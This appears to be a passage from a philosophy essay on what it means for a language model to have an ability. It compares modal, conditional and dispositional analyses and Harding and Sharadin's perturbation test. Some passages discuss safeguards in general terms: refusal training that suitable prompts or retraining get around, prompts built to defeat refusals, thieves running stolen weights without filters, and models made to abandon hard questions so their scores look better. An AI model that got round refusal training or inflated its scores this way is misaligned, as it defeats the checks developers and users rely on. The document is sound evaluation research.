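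On the possibility view, a player doesn't even have to hit the bullseye to count as able to hit it. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, imagine a small child called Susie, who hardly ever hits the board but says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. A bullseye is compatible with the state of her arm and the board before she throws, so the analysis makes her claim plainly true. Most of us wouldn't accept the claim, though we might also hesitate to call it false. Schwarz, in *Santorio on being neither able nor unable*, describes the same discomfort about a mediocre player, since it sounds wrong to say either that she is able to hit the bullseye or that she isn't.

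Like the darts player, a language model that answered every multiplication problem with random digits could succeed by luck, so on the modal analysis it can multiply.

Kenny's second law concerns "or":

$$\Diamond(A \lor B) \rightarrow (\Diamond A \lor \Diamond B)$$

Someone holding a shuffled pack face down can pick a card that is red or black, since any card will do, but they can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. On the possibility view, if they can pick a card that is red or black, there is a relevant situation in which they do. The card they pick in that situation is either red or black. If it is red, there is a relevant situation in which they pick a red card, so they can pick a red card. If it is black, they can pick a black one for the same reason. The view therefore implies that they have an ability they lack.

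Suppose a model is asked whether a 400-digit number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. It has no way to work this out, so it answers "even" or "odd" at random. It can give an answer that is either right or wrong, but it can't give a right answer on request, or a wrong one. If it could reliably give the wrong answer, it would have solved the problem, because a user could just reverse what it said. Yet under the modal analysis the model has the ability to answer correctly, since it does so in half of its samples.

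The same philosophers of machine learning who adapted the view to models have a more extreme case, an imaginary model called UNIFORM. It ignores its input and draws every token at random, with equal odds. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance that it produces a particular ten-token answer is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10}=10^{-50}$$

If a computer had drawn a billion answers a second from UNIFORM since the Big Bang, it would have drawn about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> by now, almost certainly without drawing the right one. But UNIFORM could still produce the right answer. If one possible success is enough to say that a model can do a task, then UNIFORM can translate from Hindi and pass a bar examination.

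Real language models raise the same difficulty. The usual procedure for turning a network's scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of zero. Unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, every model has some chance of writing any text that fits within its length limit. All these models would therefore have the same abilities under a possibility view that requires only one success.

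### Ways of repairing the view

In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) argues that a lucky success proves ability on that occasion, a view he and his colleagues had earlier rejected. He notes that it sounds incoherent to say that Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but that she can't hit it. Suppose she hits it once in a thousand throws. If we ask how likely it is that she will be able to hit the bullseye at three o'clock, the natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, which Susie lacks, the answer should be zero.

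This is a good argument about single throws, but it does little to support the possibility view of models. Mandelkern assumes everyone agrees that doing something once doesn't show a general ability to do it, and claims such as "this model can multiply" are nearly always general. His argument also counts against the simple modal analysis, which implies it is certain before the throw that Susie can hit the bullseye.

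Another response is to use a weaker logic. K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, doesn't include the law that whatever happens is possible, so the darts example no longer refutes the analysis. The card example still does, because the law about "or" is provable even in K. Dropping the first law is also hard to justify, because condition C consists of facts about the actual situation, and it is unclear how the actual situation could fail to meet it.

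Mark Brown made a more promising change in 1988. On his analysis, someone is able to do a thing if there is an available *set* of worlds in all of which they do it. When someone draws from a face-down pack, the available set contains some worlds where the card is red and some where it is black. The card is red or black in all of them, so the person is able to draw a card that is red or black. No available set contains only worlds where the card is red, or only worlds where it is black, so the person has neither the ability to draw a red card nor the ability to draw a black one. The darts player lacks the ability for the same reason, as her throws land all over the wall. Later philosophers, including Sophie Kikkert, have developed views of this type, on which an agent must succeed reliably enough across nearby worlds.

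The version for language models already has this structure. Each choice of prompt and sampler gives a set of possible outputs, and a model has the ability if enough of the outputs are correct for at least one choice. Under any prompt, the model that guesses "even" or "odd" is right only half the time and UNIFORM is almost never right, so neither has the ability. The possibility view doesn't settle how many correct outputs are enough.

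The set does have to include all the random draws. A sampler's randomness comes from a starting number called the seed, and in principle a model given the same seed and the same prompt produces the same answer every time. If testers could choose the seed as they choose the prompt, they could pick one that gave a lucky answer and make the model repeat it. Testers therefore have to average over seeds under this view, even though a seed is a background condition in the ordinary sense.

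Mandelkern and colleagues object that Brown's analysis makes "cannot but" too weak. "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she is bound to eat one. On Brown's analysis, it means only that every available set contains some world in which she eats one, so that whatever she does, she *might*. This weaker meaning may be about right for language models, since engineers who complain that a model can't help making things up usually mean that it does so some of the time under every prompt they have tried.

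Requiring reliable success still doesn't rule out a prompting strategy that solves the task for the model. A prompting strategy is any procedure that turns a test question into an input, so it can calculate the answer first. Given 23 + 34, it could produce the input "Repeat this number: 57." A model that can copy numbers will then get every sum right, so on the possibility view it can add.

The natural remedy is to restrict which conditions count, for example to normal ones. Mandelkern and colleagues tried this for Susie and found that it excludes too much. Susie speaks English, so she can utter the opening sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, though a small child doing so would be at least as abnormal as one hitting a bullseye. Similarly, a model may be able to write a limerick about Andorran tax law even if no normal user will ever ask for one. Letting Susie's abilities determine which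 conditions count doesn't help either, because a lucky bullseye is compatible with everything else she is able to do. A definition of ability that relies on a prior list of abilities also explains very little.

Schwarz keeps the same range of situations but restricts what counts as doing the thing. A man who knows the numerals but not the digits of π can say "three, one, four, one, five" and so on, so in one sense he can recite the first ten digits of π. In the more usual sense he can't, because he doesn't know which numerals to say. Schwarz proposes that the usual sense requires a world in which the person does it non-accidentally, roughly by deciding to do it and having good reason to expect success from that decision alone. This also solves the problem with the darts and the cards. Like the man with the numerals, the copying model can write the correct sum, "57", but it isn't adding.

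A model may not decide anything or have reasons to expect success, so Schwarz's definition doesn't apply to models unchanged. It needs some replacement, such as requiring that the answer depend on the two numbers through the model's own computation. The copying prompt would then no longer be a counterexample to the possibility view. But even a long record of successes would no longer be enough to establish an ability, and the view would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

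### Whether disputes about "can" are only verbal

On the modal analysis, the customer and the engineer disagreed about model A because they were holding different facts fixed. Once they both say which facts those are, they might still disagree only about whether the company should rewrite the prompt.

Many disputes remain even after context has settled which conditions to hold fixed. Two engineers may agree to hold only the weights fixed and still disagree about whether any prompt would bring model A above 90%. They can settle this only by searching for prompts or by understanding the network.

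There can also be a real disagreement about which facts to hold fixed. Garrett reports a complaint by the philosopher James Van Cleve about a man menaced by a crocodile. Relative to some facts the man can escape, relative to others he can't, and on Lewis's theory there is no further fact about whether he can escape all things considered. The complaint is partly fair, but the man's situation determines which facts matter. The fixed facts are the ones he can't change, such as the distance to the nearest tree and the speed of his legs, and they don't include the direction in which he runs. Similarly, when a regulator asks whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the facts to hold fixed depend on the regulator's concern. The company's filter is one of them if the concern is ordinary customers, but not if it is thieves who might copy the weights, because they would run the model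 without the filter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper worry, that what someone is able to do shouldn't depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them. For models, at least, it needn't, because Model A's success rate under each prompt is the same whoever is talking about it. The speaker's interests affect only which of those rates "can" refers to.

We can also hold too much fixed. Garrett imagines a garden gate that stood open all day on 1 May 1921. A man who strolled past it that day could have closed it, though nobody did. If we hold a model's prompt and seed fixed, the model can give only the answer it gave. Concluding from one wrong answer that the model can't do the task is like concluding that nobody could have closed the gate because it stayed open.

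### Model A

If the view requires only one possible success, model A can multiply even when the prompt asks for the bare answer, because its 2% success rate is above zero. UNIFORM passes that test too, so we learn nothing from a pass. If the view requires reliable success, whether model A can multiply depends on whether its 40% success rate when the prompt asks for steps counts as reliable.

On this view, we must also consider conditions that are not in the table. Suppose we sample a hundred worked answers to each problem and return the most common one. If model A gets each problem right about 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the correct product will appear about forty times and win almost every vote. If it instead always solves the same 40% of the problems and always fails the rest, voting will change nothing. In the first case, model A could multiply reliably all along,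 even though each answer was more likely to be wrong than right.

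## The conditional view: a model can do what it would do if it tried

A language model that copies out "57" because the prompt told it to isn't trying to add 23 and 34. That seems the obvious reason to deny that it can add, but trying plays no part in the possibility view. On an older account, people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. Hume described liberty as a power of acting or not acting "according to the determinations of the will", and G. E. Moore developed the idea in 1912.

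### Success if one tried

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classical version:

$$S \text{ can } A \iff \text{if } S \text{ tried to } A,\ S \text{ would } A$$

To evaluate whether S would succeed if S tried, philosophers who follow Robert Stalnaker consider the possible situations in which S tries. They take the one most like the actual situation and ask whether S succeeds there. The conditional view is then a special case of the possibility view, where trying is part of the condition the situation must meet.

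The conditional view handles Susie, the child playing darts, better than the simple possibility view does. If she tried to say the opening sentence of the *Tractatus*, she would say it, so she can. It is hard to say whether she would hit the bullseye if she tried, and Mandelkern and colleagues think this explains why we hesitate over whether she can.

Moore used "choose" where later versions use "try". According to Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, philosophers changed the word because people do some things without choosing to, and sometimes choose to do something they are able to do but still fail. Trying seemed safer because it need not be a separate mental event before the action. To try to do something is to do whatever one thinks it requires, provided the rest of the world cooperates.

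Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample in 1968. He imagines that someone offers him a bowl of red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his arm. But he can't bring himself to try, so it seems he can't take one.

The analysis can also imply that someone lacks an ability they have, as in J. L. Austin's example of a good golfer who misses a short putt. The golfer tried to hole it, so the nearest situation in which he tries is the actual one, and there he misses. The analysis therefore implies that he wasn't able to hole the putt, though a good golfer surely can hole a short putt. Similarly, if a language model gets 23 + 34 right in 99 samples out of 100, the analysis implies that it wasn't able to do the sum in the remaining sample.

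A defender of the conditional view can answer that the golfer lacked only the specific ability to hole that putt at that moment. Another option is to adopt Romy Jaster's 2020 account, which requires success in a large enough share of the relevant situations in which the person intends to do the thing. A good golfer meets that standard despite one miss.

Neither reply helps with the case of the sweets. Donald Davidson thought the problem was the verb "try", because one can always ask whether the person is able to try. He proposed instead that a person can do something intentionally if they would do it given beliefs and desires that made it reasonable. But according to the encyclopedia, Lehrer's man is incapable of wanting a red sweet, so one can ask the same question about wanting.

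### Trying to do something else

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but allow the person to try something other than the thing itself:

$$S \text{ can } A \iff \text{for some available action } B,\ \text{if } S \text{ tried to } B,\ S \text{ would } A$$

Suppose the golfer aimed to the left of a tree and a freak gust blew the ball off course, but aiming to the right would have worked. He was able to make the shot, because he could have tried something that would have succeeded. The change also explains how a healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, even though he would breathe oddly if he tried to breathe normally. He can try to do some work, and he will breathe normally while he does it.

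An action is available, roughly, if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing A or of avoiding A. Usually this requires knowing that the action would have that result. In an example from Timothy Williamson, Lizzie faces a hundred buttons and doesn't know that the seventh is the one that wins a prize. She can press any button, including the seventh, yet in the most natural sense it isn't true that she can win. A bystander who knows the answer might still say that she can, because she only has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues call this an objective reading, which takes account of facts Lizzie doesn't know. The model that answers "even" or "odd" at random resembles Lizzie, because nothing in it connects the right word to the number.

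Lehrer's man couldn't reasonably decide to take a sweet, so taking one isn't available to him, and the analysis no longer implies that he can.

Kittle changes the example so that the man doesn't realise he has a phobia. He might deliberate sensibly, decide to take a red sweet, and still be unable to try. The repaired analysis then wrongly implies that he can take it. Kittle thinks further repairs won't help, because on the notion of trying that these analyses need, trying to do something is acting, described in a way that leaves success open. Asking whether the man can try is therefore asking whether he can act, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain. If the condition of availability answers that question correctly, it can replace the whole analysis, including the conditional. If it doesn't, examples like Lehrer's are still counterexamples.

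Mandelkern and colleagues accept some circularity because they want to clarify "can", not reduce it to something else. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, find the circularity acceptable in a theory of what ability sentences mean but not in an explanation of what abilities are. They argue that such theories rely on the ability to perform basic actions without explaining it. They conclude from the record of past attempts that probably no conditional approach will succeed.

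Kittle also objects to how Mandelkern and colleagues define general abilities, which is by what a person can do in enough normal situations. An officer who asks whether a bridge can hold a company of soldiers marching in step is asking about unusual conditions, and so is a tester who asks whether a chatbot can be tricked into explaining how to make a poison. Kittle proposes that the speaker's intentions determine which conditions matter, which fits how people test language models.

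"This elevator is able to carry 3,000 pounds" is true, even though elevators don't try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that somebody else does the trying in such cases, so the elevator has the ability because it would carry the weight if an operator loaded it and pressed "up". One could likewise say that a language model is able to add if a user who tried to get a sum from it would get one. But this doesn't exclude the copying prompt, because a user who already knows that the answer is 57 can easily make the model print it. To exclude that prompt, we need something like trying in the model itself.

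### Harding and Sharadin's definition

Harding and Sharadin try to supply it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They invented UNIFORM and adapted the possibility view to language models, partly to show where that view falls short. They also follow the tight convention about what counts as the model.

They think any account of a model's abilities should meet three requirements, which they illustrate with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. First, it should take reliability into account. One correct verdict could be luck, so the more reliably Kevin succeeds, the better the evidence that he has the ability. Second, it should separate competence from performance. Kevin keeps his skill when he is distracted or the light is poor, and a model likewise shouldn't gain or lose an ability when the prompt is reworded.

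Finally, coincidental success shouldn't count. Kevin might judge every vase in a test correctly because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, when the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Neither result would show that he can detect a forgery. The possibility view meets the first two requirements if it demands reliable success, but it fails this one.

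Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional. A model M is able to do A if and only if there is some set of background conditions B under which the following holds reliably across the questions q that test for A: if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at doing A, then M succeeds at A. In symbols:

$$M \text{ can } A \iff \exists B:\ \text{reliably across } q,\quad D_A(q,B)\rightarrow \text{Success}_A(q,B)$$

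Here D<sub>A</sub>(q, B) means that the output to question q under conditions B is directed at A. This clause takes the place of trying in the classical analysis, and Harding and Sharadin call it trying for convenience, though they say the name doesn't matter. It describes the output rather than an earlier act by the model, so it is also consistent with Davidson's warning about verbs of action.

An explanation of this kind predicts what the model would do if the input were different. If a model printed "57" because it was adding, it should print something else when the numbers change, and it should print "57" again when only the wording changes. Harding and Sharadin turn these predictions into a test, on which an output is directed at a task if it changes when the input is altered in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the input is altered in other ways.

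### The test on 23 + 34

The table applies the test to three prompts. Each prompt ends by asking for 23 + 34, and the model answers 57. The new outputs are what we would expect, with arbitrary numbers in the last row.

| Instruction before the question | Output when 23 becomes 24 | Output when "+" becomes "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58 | 57 | yes |
| always output 57 | 57 | 57 | no |
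| always output a random number from 50 to 60 | 52 | 54 | no |

When the model is instructed to output 57, its answer doesn't depend on the numbers being added, and when it is instructed to output a random number, its answer changes even if the sum hasn't. A tester can also directly check the rival explanation that the model is just repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, replacing "57" with another number should change the output, and replacing "output" with "say" should not.

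Harding and Sharadin build the test into a five-step procedure for evaluating whether a model can do something:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions. For addition, these could be pairs of two-digit numbers, with the correct sum as the standard of success.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and samplers, and carry out the next two steps for each.
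3. Put every question to the model under those conditions and record its outputs.
4. Test whether each output is directed at the task, using a test fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that aren't.
5. If under at least one set of conditions the model reliably succeeds on the questions that remain, conclude that it has the ability. Otherwise conclude that it doesn't.

Testers can narrow the procedure to a particular use of the model by varying only the conditions that will vary in that use. For a chatbot on a website, this is usually just the prompt. Similarly, Kevin could work for an auctioneer who handles only vases he has memorised, even though he has no general ability to spot forgeries.

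Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that a behavioural test has limits. It can't distinguish two abilities that would never produce different outputs, which might be the case for understanding a language and being sensitive to which words occur together. For a task like translation, nearly every change to the input is relevant, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. In such cases a tester may have to look inside the network. Their definition allows this because it depends on the best explanation of the output, not on a particular test.

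### Prompts, written steps and refusals

The main practical benefit of the analysis is that it splits a success rate into two parts. Leaving coincidental successes aside:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

Suppose a base model answers a bare question only 30% of the time and otherwise continues with more questions. If 90% of these attempts are right, it will score 27%. A few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the question, might raise the rate of attempts to nearly 100% and the score to nearly 90%. Harding and Sharadin suggest that this is one effect of such prompts, because the examples help settle which task the model is to perform. They say that asking for written steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed without changing the rate of attempts.

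Solved examples can also raise the second factor, because they can demonstrate a method as well as identify a task. Testers can investigate which factors the examples raise by checking whether the model's failures without them are wrong answers or something other than answers.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that such training usually leaves the model's ability intact. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, common versions penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, suitable prompts get around it, and further training easily undoes it. On their analysis, refusal training makes the model less likely to try to write hate speech, for example, but doesn't affect whether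 it would succeed if it tried. They recommend reporting the model's propensity to try as a separate figure where people care about how often it will actually do something.

Researchers who test safeguards already rely on a similar distinction. Andy Zou and colleagues, who studied prompts designed to defeat refusals, counted a prompt as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful task, even if its instructions were poor. They used human judgement to decide what counted as an attempt, and the perturbation test could make that judgement less arbitrary.

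The analysis also matters for comparing models. HELM, a well-known set of evaluations, used the same prompts for every model to avoid "model-specific incantations". Harding and Sharadin would rather find the conditions that suit each model best, because the same prompt may hinder one model and not another. They also require that the model try, which excludes prompts that suit a model only because they contain the answers.

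### If refusal training were perfect

Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think we would then want to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet, as in Lehrer's example of the bowl of sweets, it might still be true that the model would write hate speech if it tried.

They doubt that the conditional has a definite truth value here, because "trying" means so little on their account. If it does have one, they would accept the repair by Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some suitable action be available to the model. On their account, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely, in that situation, to produce an output that counts as performing it. If perfect training leaves no chance of such an output, the model no longer has the ability.

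This reply works better for models than for people. Kittle complained that "available" presupposes the notion of ability, but a tester can estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of output without knowing what it is able to do. The other half of his dilemma still applies, because if probability is a good enough account of what a model can try, it might be a good enough account of ability in general. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes this simpler approach and leaves out trying. It counts a task as feasible for a model when the probability of a correct solution is above a set margin, and assigns tasks with a negligible probability to a "null set". This definition gives the expected result for the perfectly trained model, but it would need another rule to exclude the copying prompt, which produces correct sums with high probability.

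Perfect refusal is also a limiting case, because ordinary sampling gives every text some chance of being produced. Harding and Sharadin therefore need a threshold below which an action no longer counts as available. Even if the ability is gone, someone who stole the weights might restore it with a little more training. On the tight convention, the retrained model is a different model, so it can have the ability while the original lacks it. Whatever survived in the original weights is more like Chomsky's competence than an ability.

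### Five attempts out of a hundred

A model might attempt only 5 of 100 questions and get all 5 right. The procedure would discard the other 95 outputs and give the model a perfect score. Harding and Sharadin foresee this problem and say that the evidence is better the more often the model tries, and that we should be wary of crediting it with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of questions.

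One problem is the small number of attempts. A model that succeeds only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about one time in twenty, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05.

A thousand attempts out of twenty thousand would fix that, but we would still need to know why the model skipped the rest. If it declines every question that mentions a weapon, the questions it answers may be just as hard as the others, and discarding the refusals is fair. If it declines the hard questions, a perfect score shows only that it can answer easy ones. Engineers can make a model skip hard questions on purpose. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) identifies signals that predict when a reasoning model will fail at a question, usually a mathematical one, and uses them to stop its reasoning early. Accuracy on the questions the model could solve stays largely the same. If testers treated the questions it abandoned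 as non-attempts, the model would look much better at mathematics without any change to its weights.

A model may be able to answer a question it abandons, so not every abandoned question should count as a failure. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied AI agents on long tasks that involved exploiting software vulnerabilities. The agents periodically restarted from a summary of their work so far. Some summaries described a goal as impossible, but the agent later achieved it in 43 cases with a DeepSeek model and 18 with a model called MiMo.

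Agents were still less likely to achieve a goal when they had judged it impossible. DeepSeek achieved 10.6% of the goals it had judged impossible, compared with 21.8% of the same goals in runs where it hadn't made that judgement. For MiMo the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%. The judgement itself may have caused part of the difference, because agents gave up sooner after restarting from a pessimistic summary. Giving up is therefore some evidence that an agent was less likely to succeed, but it doesn't show that the agent was unable to. The fairest way to report results is to give the number of attempts, the success rate among them, and whether the skipped questions were harder.

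### Whether "trying" is more than a label

A pocket calculator passes the perturbation test, because its answer changes when 23 is replaced with 24 but not when 23 is typed as 023. If trying amounts to no more than passing this test, then a calculator tries to add.

Harding and Sharadin can accept that, since they don't claim that language models have a will. Others have argued that some AI systems meet more demanding standards. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that crediting AI systems with goals is less controversial than crediting them with beliefs, because people don't usually think that having a goal requires a mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that almost all the theories it considers allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. On one popular theory, a desire is just a suitable set of dispositions.

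Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), are more cautious. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that they promote goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. Harding and Sharadin's analysis doesn't depend on the answer, because an output can be directed at adding two numbers even if the model has no lasting goals.

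A more serious difficulty is recognising a failed attempt. Suppose a model never carries when it adds. It answers 52 to "27 + 35", 53 to "28 + 35", and 52 to "27 plus 35". By the perturbation test, the model is trying to add and failing, which is what we would say of a child who made the same mistake. But we can predict the outputs better by supposing that the model is adding each column and dropping the carry, which it does perfectly. If the best explanation of the outputs determines what the model was trying to do, it never tried to add, and a tester should discard all of these answers. Any consistent mistake could be redescribed in this way as success at some other task, so a model would never count as consistently failing at anything.

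The perturbation test is good at excluding copied and random answers, but it can't by itself distinguish a failed attempt at one task from success at another. We have more evidence that the child is trying to add, because she says so and accepts the correction when a teacher shows her the missing carry. A tester could look for similar evidence in a model, such as whether it changes its answer when asked to check it, or whether its written steps include a carry and later drop it. Evidence of this kind would give us reason to say that the model was trying to add.

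### Whether only agents have abilities

Some philosophers would object to this whole discussion because, like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reserve abilities for agents. The philosopher Helen Steward argues that agents are special because to act is to exercise a two-way power, one that the agent could also refrain from exercising at that moment. An acid that dissolves zinc can't refrain, and a language model doesn't seem able to either, since even a refusal is a continuation of the text.

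But people ascribe abilities to many things that aren't agents. Kittle cites a biochemistry textbook that says certain enzymes aren't able to digest fibrous proteins, and physicists who hoped that the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider would be able to detect the Higgs boson. Harding and Sharadin use his examples to support speaking about models in the same way. The examples don't refute the encyclopedia, which is stipulating how it will use a word, but they show that "this model can multiply" may be literally true in ordinary English. Whether a system can refrain may matter a great deal for free will and blame, but it matters much less to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, who needs to know what the model would produce.

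Kittle, however, drew up his list as an argument against conditional analyses. An asteroid heading for Earth may be able to cause a mass extinction, and that ability doesn't depend on what the asteroid or any person might try. So the examples that justify talking about a model's abilities also count against explaining ability as success if one tried. Harding and Sharadin can reply that their account covers only machine-learning models and replaces trying with something less demanding. That is a fair defence of their definition as a tool for testing models, but the definition can't be a general account of what "able" means, because nobody would explain an asteroid's impact as directed at anything.

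### Model A

When model A writes out its steps, a tester can read them and see whether it is multiplying. If it always is, then 40% is its success rate when it tries, and the conditional view, like the possibility view, leaves open whether that is reliable enough. If instead half of its replies give a general explanation of long multiplication and never reach a product, only 50 replies in 100 are attempts. Since 40 of those are right, model A succeeds in 80% of its attempts, which is a much better case for saying that it can multiply.

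If the tester applies the perturbation test literally, an answer counts only if it matches another drawn after a change of wording. Suppose model A gets each problem right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered. Both answers will be right in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, and two wrong answers will almost never match. The tester would discard about 84% of the answers, including more than half of the correct ones. Nearly all the rest would be right, so model A would seem to multiply almost perfectly whenever it tried. But a slip in the middle of a long calculation is a failed attempt at multiplying, and discarding it hides what the tester wanted to measure. The written steps are a better guide to whether the model tried.

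When the prompt asks only for the answer, there are no steps to read, so we can't tell from the digits alone whether a wrong product is a failed attempt or just a plausible-looking number of about the right length. On the conditional view, we can credit model A with the ability without knowing which it is, because one set of conditions is enough, and the prompt that asks for steps is the better candidate for those conditions.

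## The dispositional view: ability as a stable pattern of response

A glass doesn't have to try to break to be fragile. If abilities are dispositions like fragility, we can ascribe them to language models without finding a substitute for trying. This would also explain why a model stored on a disk is able to write a sonnet, just as a glass is still fragile when it is safe in a cupboard. But this only helps if we know what fragility is, and the obvious definition is wrong.

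### Why "it would break if struck" does not define fragility

The obvious definition is a conditional, much like the one for ability in terms of trying:

$$x \text{ is disposed to break when struck} \iff \text{if } x \text{ were struck, } x \text{ would break}$$

C. B. Martin published one kind of counterexample in 1994, the fink, which would remove or add a disposition at the moment it was tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crystal glass that would turn to steel if anything were about to strike it. The glass is fragile now, but it wouldn't break if struck. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) describes an electrical version, in which a live wire has a safety device that would cut the current as soon as anyone touched it. A dead wire could have the opposite device, which would switch the current on, so the wire would conduct if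 touched even though it has no disposition to conduct now.

Mark Johnston had described another kind in 1992. A glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile, but the packing would stop it from breaking. The packing is a mask. Unlike a fink, a mask leaves the disposition in place and only stops it from showing. There are also mimics, such as a concrete block attached to a bomb that explodes if the block is hit. The block would break if struck, but it isn't fragile.

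All of these have counterparts in language models. If a chatbot service switched to a much smaller model whenever a question mentioned toxins, the switch would act as a fink, because the service would lose its knowledge of chemistry just when someone asked about it. A filter that deletes forbidden answers is a mask. The prompt "Repeat this number: 57" produces a mimic, because it makes a model that can only copy behave as if it could add.

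Vetter and Jaster conclude that a disposition depends mainly on an object's own stable make-up, while the conditional also depends on the object's surroundings. In 1997 David Lewis tried to repair the definition by holding the make-up fixed. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some internal property that would combine with a blow to cause breaking, provided the glass kept the property for long enough. This works for the glass that turns to steel, because that glass would lose the property, but not for the packed glass, which would keep the property and still not break. Philosophers disagree about whether any conditional can define a disposition.

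### Rebuilding ability on dispositions

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara noticed that the conditional analysis of ability fails in the same ways. A gymnast on a rocking boat would fall over if she tried to do a handstand, but she hasn't lost the ability, just as the packed glass hasn't lost its fragility. They concluded that it was right to connect ability with trying but wrong to express the connection as a simple conditional. Fara's version, from 2008, uses a disposition instead:

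$$S \text{ has the ability to } A \text{ in } C \iff S \text{ has the disposition to } A \text{ when, in } C,\ S \text{ tries to } A$$

C stands for the circumstances. Vihvelin's version adds Lewis's repair, which requires the person to have some internal property that, if she kept it, would cause the action together with her trying.

The case of the phobic man and the red sweets is still a problem, and Vetter and Jaster discuss a similar one. Betty is in a coma and can't raise her arm. She could try to raise it only if she were awake, and then she would succeed, so she seems to have the disposition but not the ability. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. He says a rubber ball nailed to a wall is no more disposed to bounce when dropped than to melt when dropped. Randolph Clarke objects that this makes dispositions depend far too much on surroundings,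 because nailing up a ball would take away its bounciness and sealing salt in an unbreakable container would make it insoluble.

Vihvelin replies instead that many abilities are bundles of dispositions. Betty may still be disposed to raise her arm if she tries, but she lacks others in the bundle, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to her desires. Vetter and Jaster think the same problem recurs for bundles. They suppose that the coma prevents Betty from having any thoughts but leaves intact every mechanism that would lead from one thought to the next. She then has all the dispositions needed to add 279 and 315 in her head, yet in one good sense she can't add them. They conclude that having an ability requires being able to start the action as well as having the mechanisms for it.

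A language model on a disk is in Betty's position. Everything that would lead from "279 + 315" to "594" is in the weights, but nothing is running. People still say that the model can add, presumably because even a model in use calculates only when a user sends it a prompt. So the objection is serious for an account of human ability but much weaker against a dispositional account of what models can do.

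Clarke's main objection concerns control. Suppose something would stop me from acting if I tried, and I can do nothing about it. I may keep the capacity to act, he writes, but "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity", so in an ordinary sense I am unable to act. Fara and Vihvelin can reply that I have lost only the specific ability and that their theory is about the general one. This is reasonable, but it limits what they have achieved. They wanted to show that people could have acted otherwise even if earlier events determined what they did, and Clarke and Ann Whittle (*Dispositional Abilities*) argue that this kind of freedom may require the specific ability.

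With a language model, it is useful to ask what the people using it can control. A thief who has the weights can remove a filter that a customer can't, so a safety assessment has to cover both the general ability of the weights and the specific ability of the product.

### Vetter's doubts and her alternative

Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* objects to defining ability in terms of trying. People scratch their noses without trying to, while thinking about something else. A cyclist keeps her balance on a wet road with movements she couldn't make on purpose, and a dancer may lose her grace when she tries to be graceful. A brilliant poet may try for days to write a poem and fail, then have one come to her while she washes the dishes. Fara's formula implies that she lacks the ability to write poems, because she isn't disposed to write one when she tries.

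Fara allows indirect ways of trying. He sometimes gets to sleep by doing long division in his head, and perhaps the poet can try to write a poem by doing the dishes. Vetter objects that this counts too much as trying. People who can't swim can work towards swimming by taking lessons, but that doesn't mean they can swim now. She also points out that one successful method doesn't establish a general disposition, just as a bridge isn't disposed to break under stress merely because it would collapse if someone dropped a helicopter on it.

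Another approach, which she finds in Gilbert Ryle and Ernest Sosa, defines an ability without mentioning trying, as a disposition to do something well when one does it at all. That suits the poet, whose poems are excellent when they come. But some actions can't be done badly, since anyone who raises an arm has succeeded in raising it. As Vetter and Jaster put it, if Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in under five seconds, he would do so successfully. The account therefore wrongly implies that he can.

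Vetter's own theory defines a disposition by its response alone. The standard conception pairs a stimulus with a response, such as striking with breaking, according to *Potentiality Chapter 2*, a handout on her book by Metaphysics of Entanglement. For Vetter, a fragile thing is one that can break easily. She calls the underlying property a potentiality, and it comes in degrees. A paving slab has some potentiality to break and a wine glass has much more, but we call only the glass fragile.

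This handles the random program UNIFORM well. UNIFORM has the potentiality to give the right answer, but to such a tiny degree that nobody would say it has the ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, potentialities obey the two laws of possibility that Kenny thought fail for ability, so his example of the face-down pack is a problem here too. Something else must explain why a potentiality isn't enough for ability.

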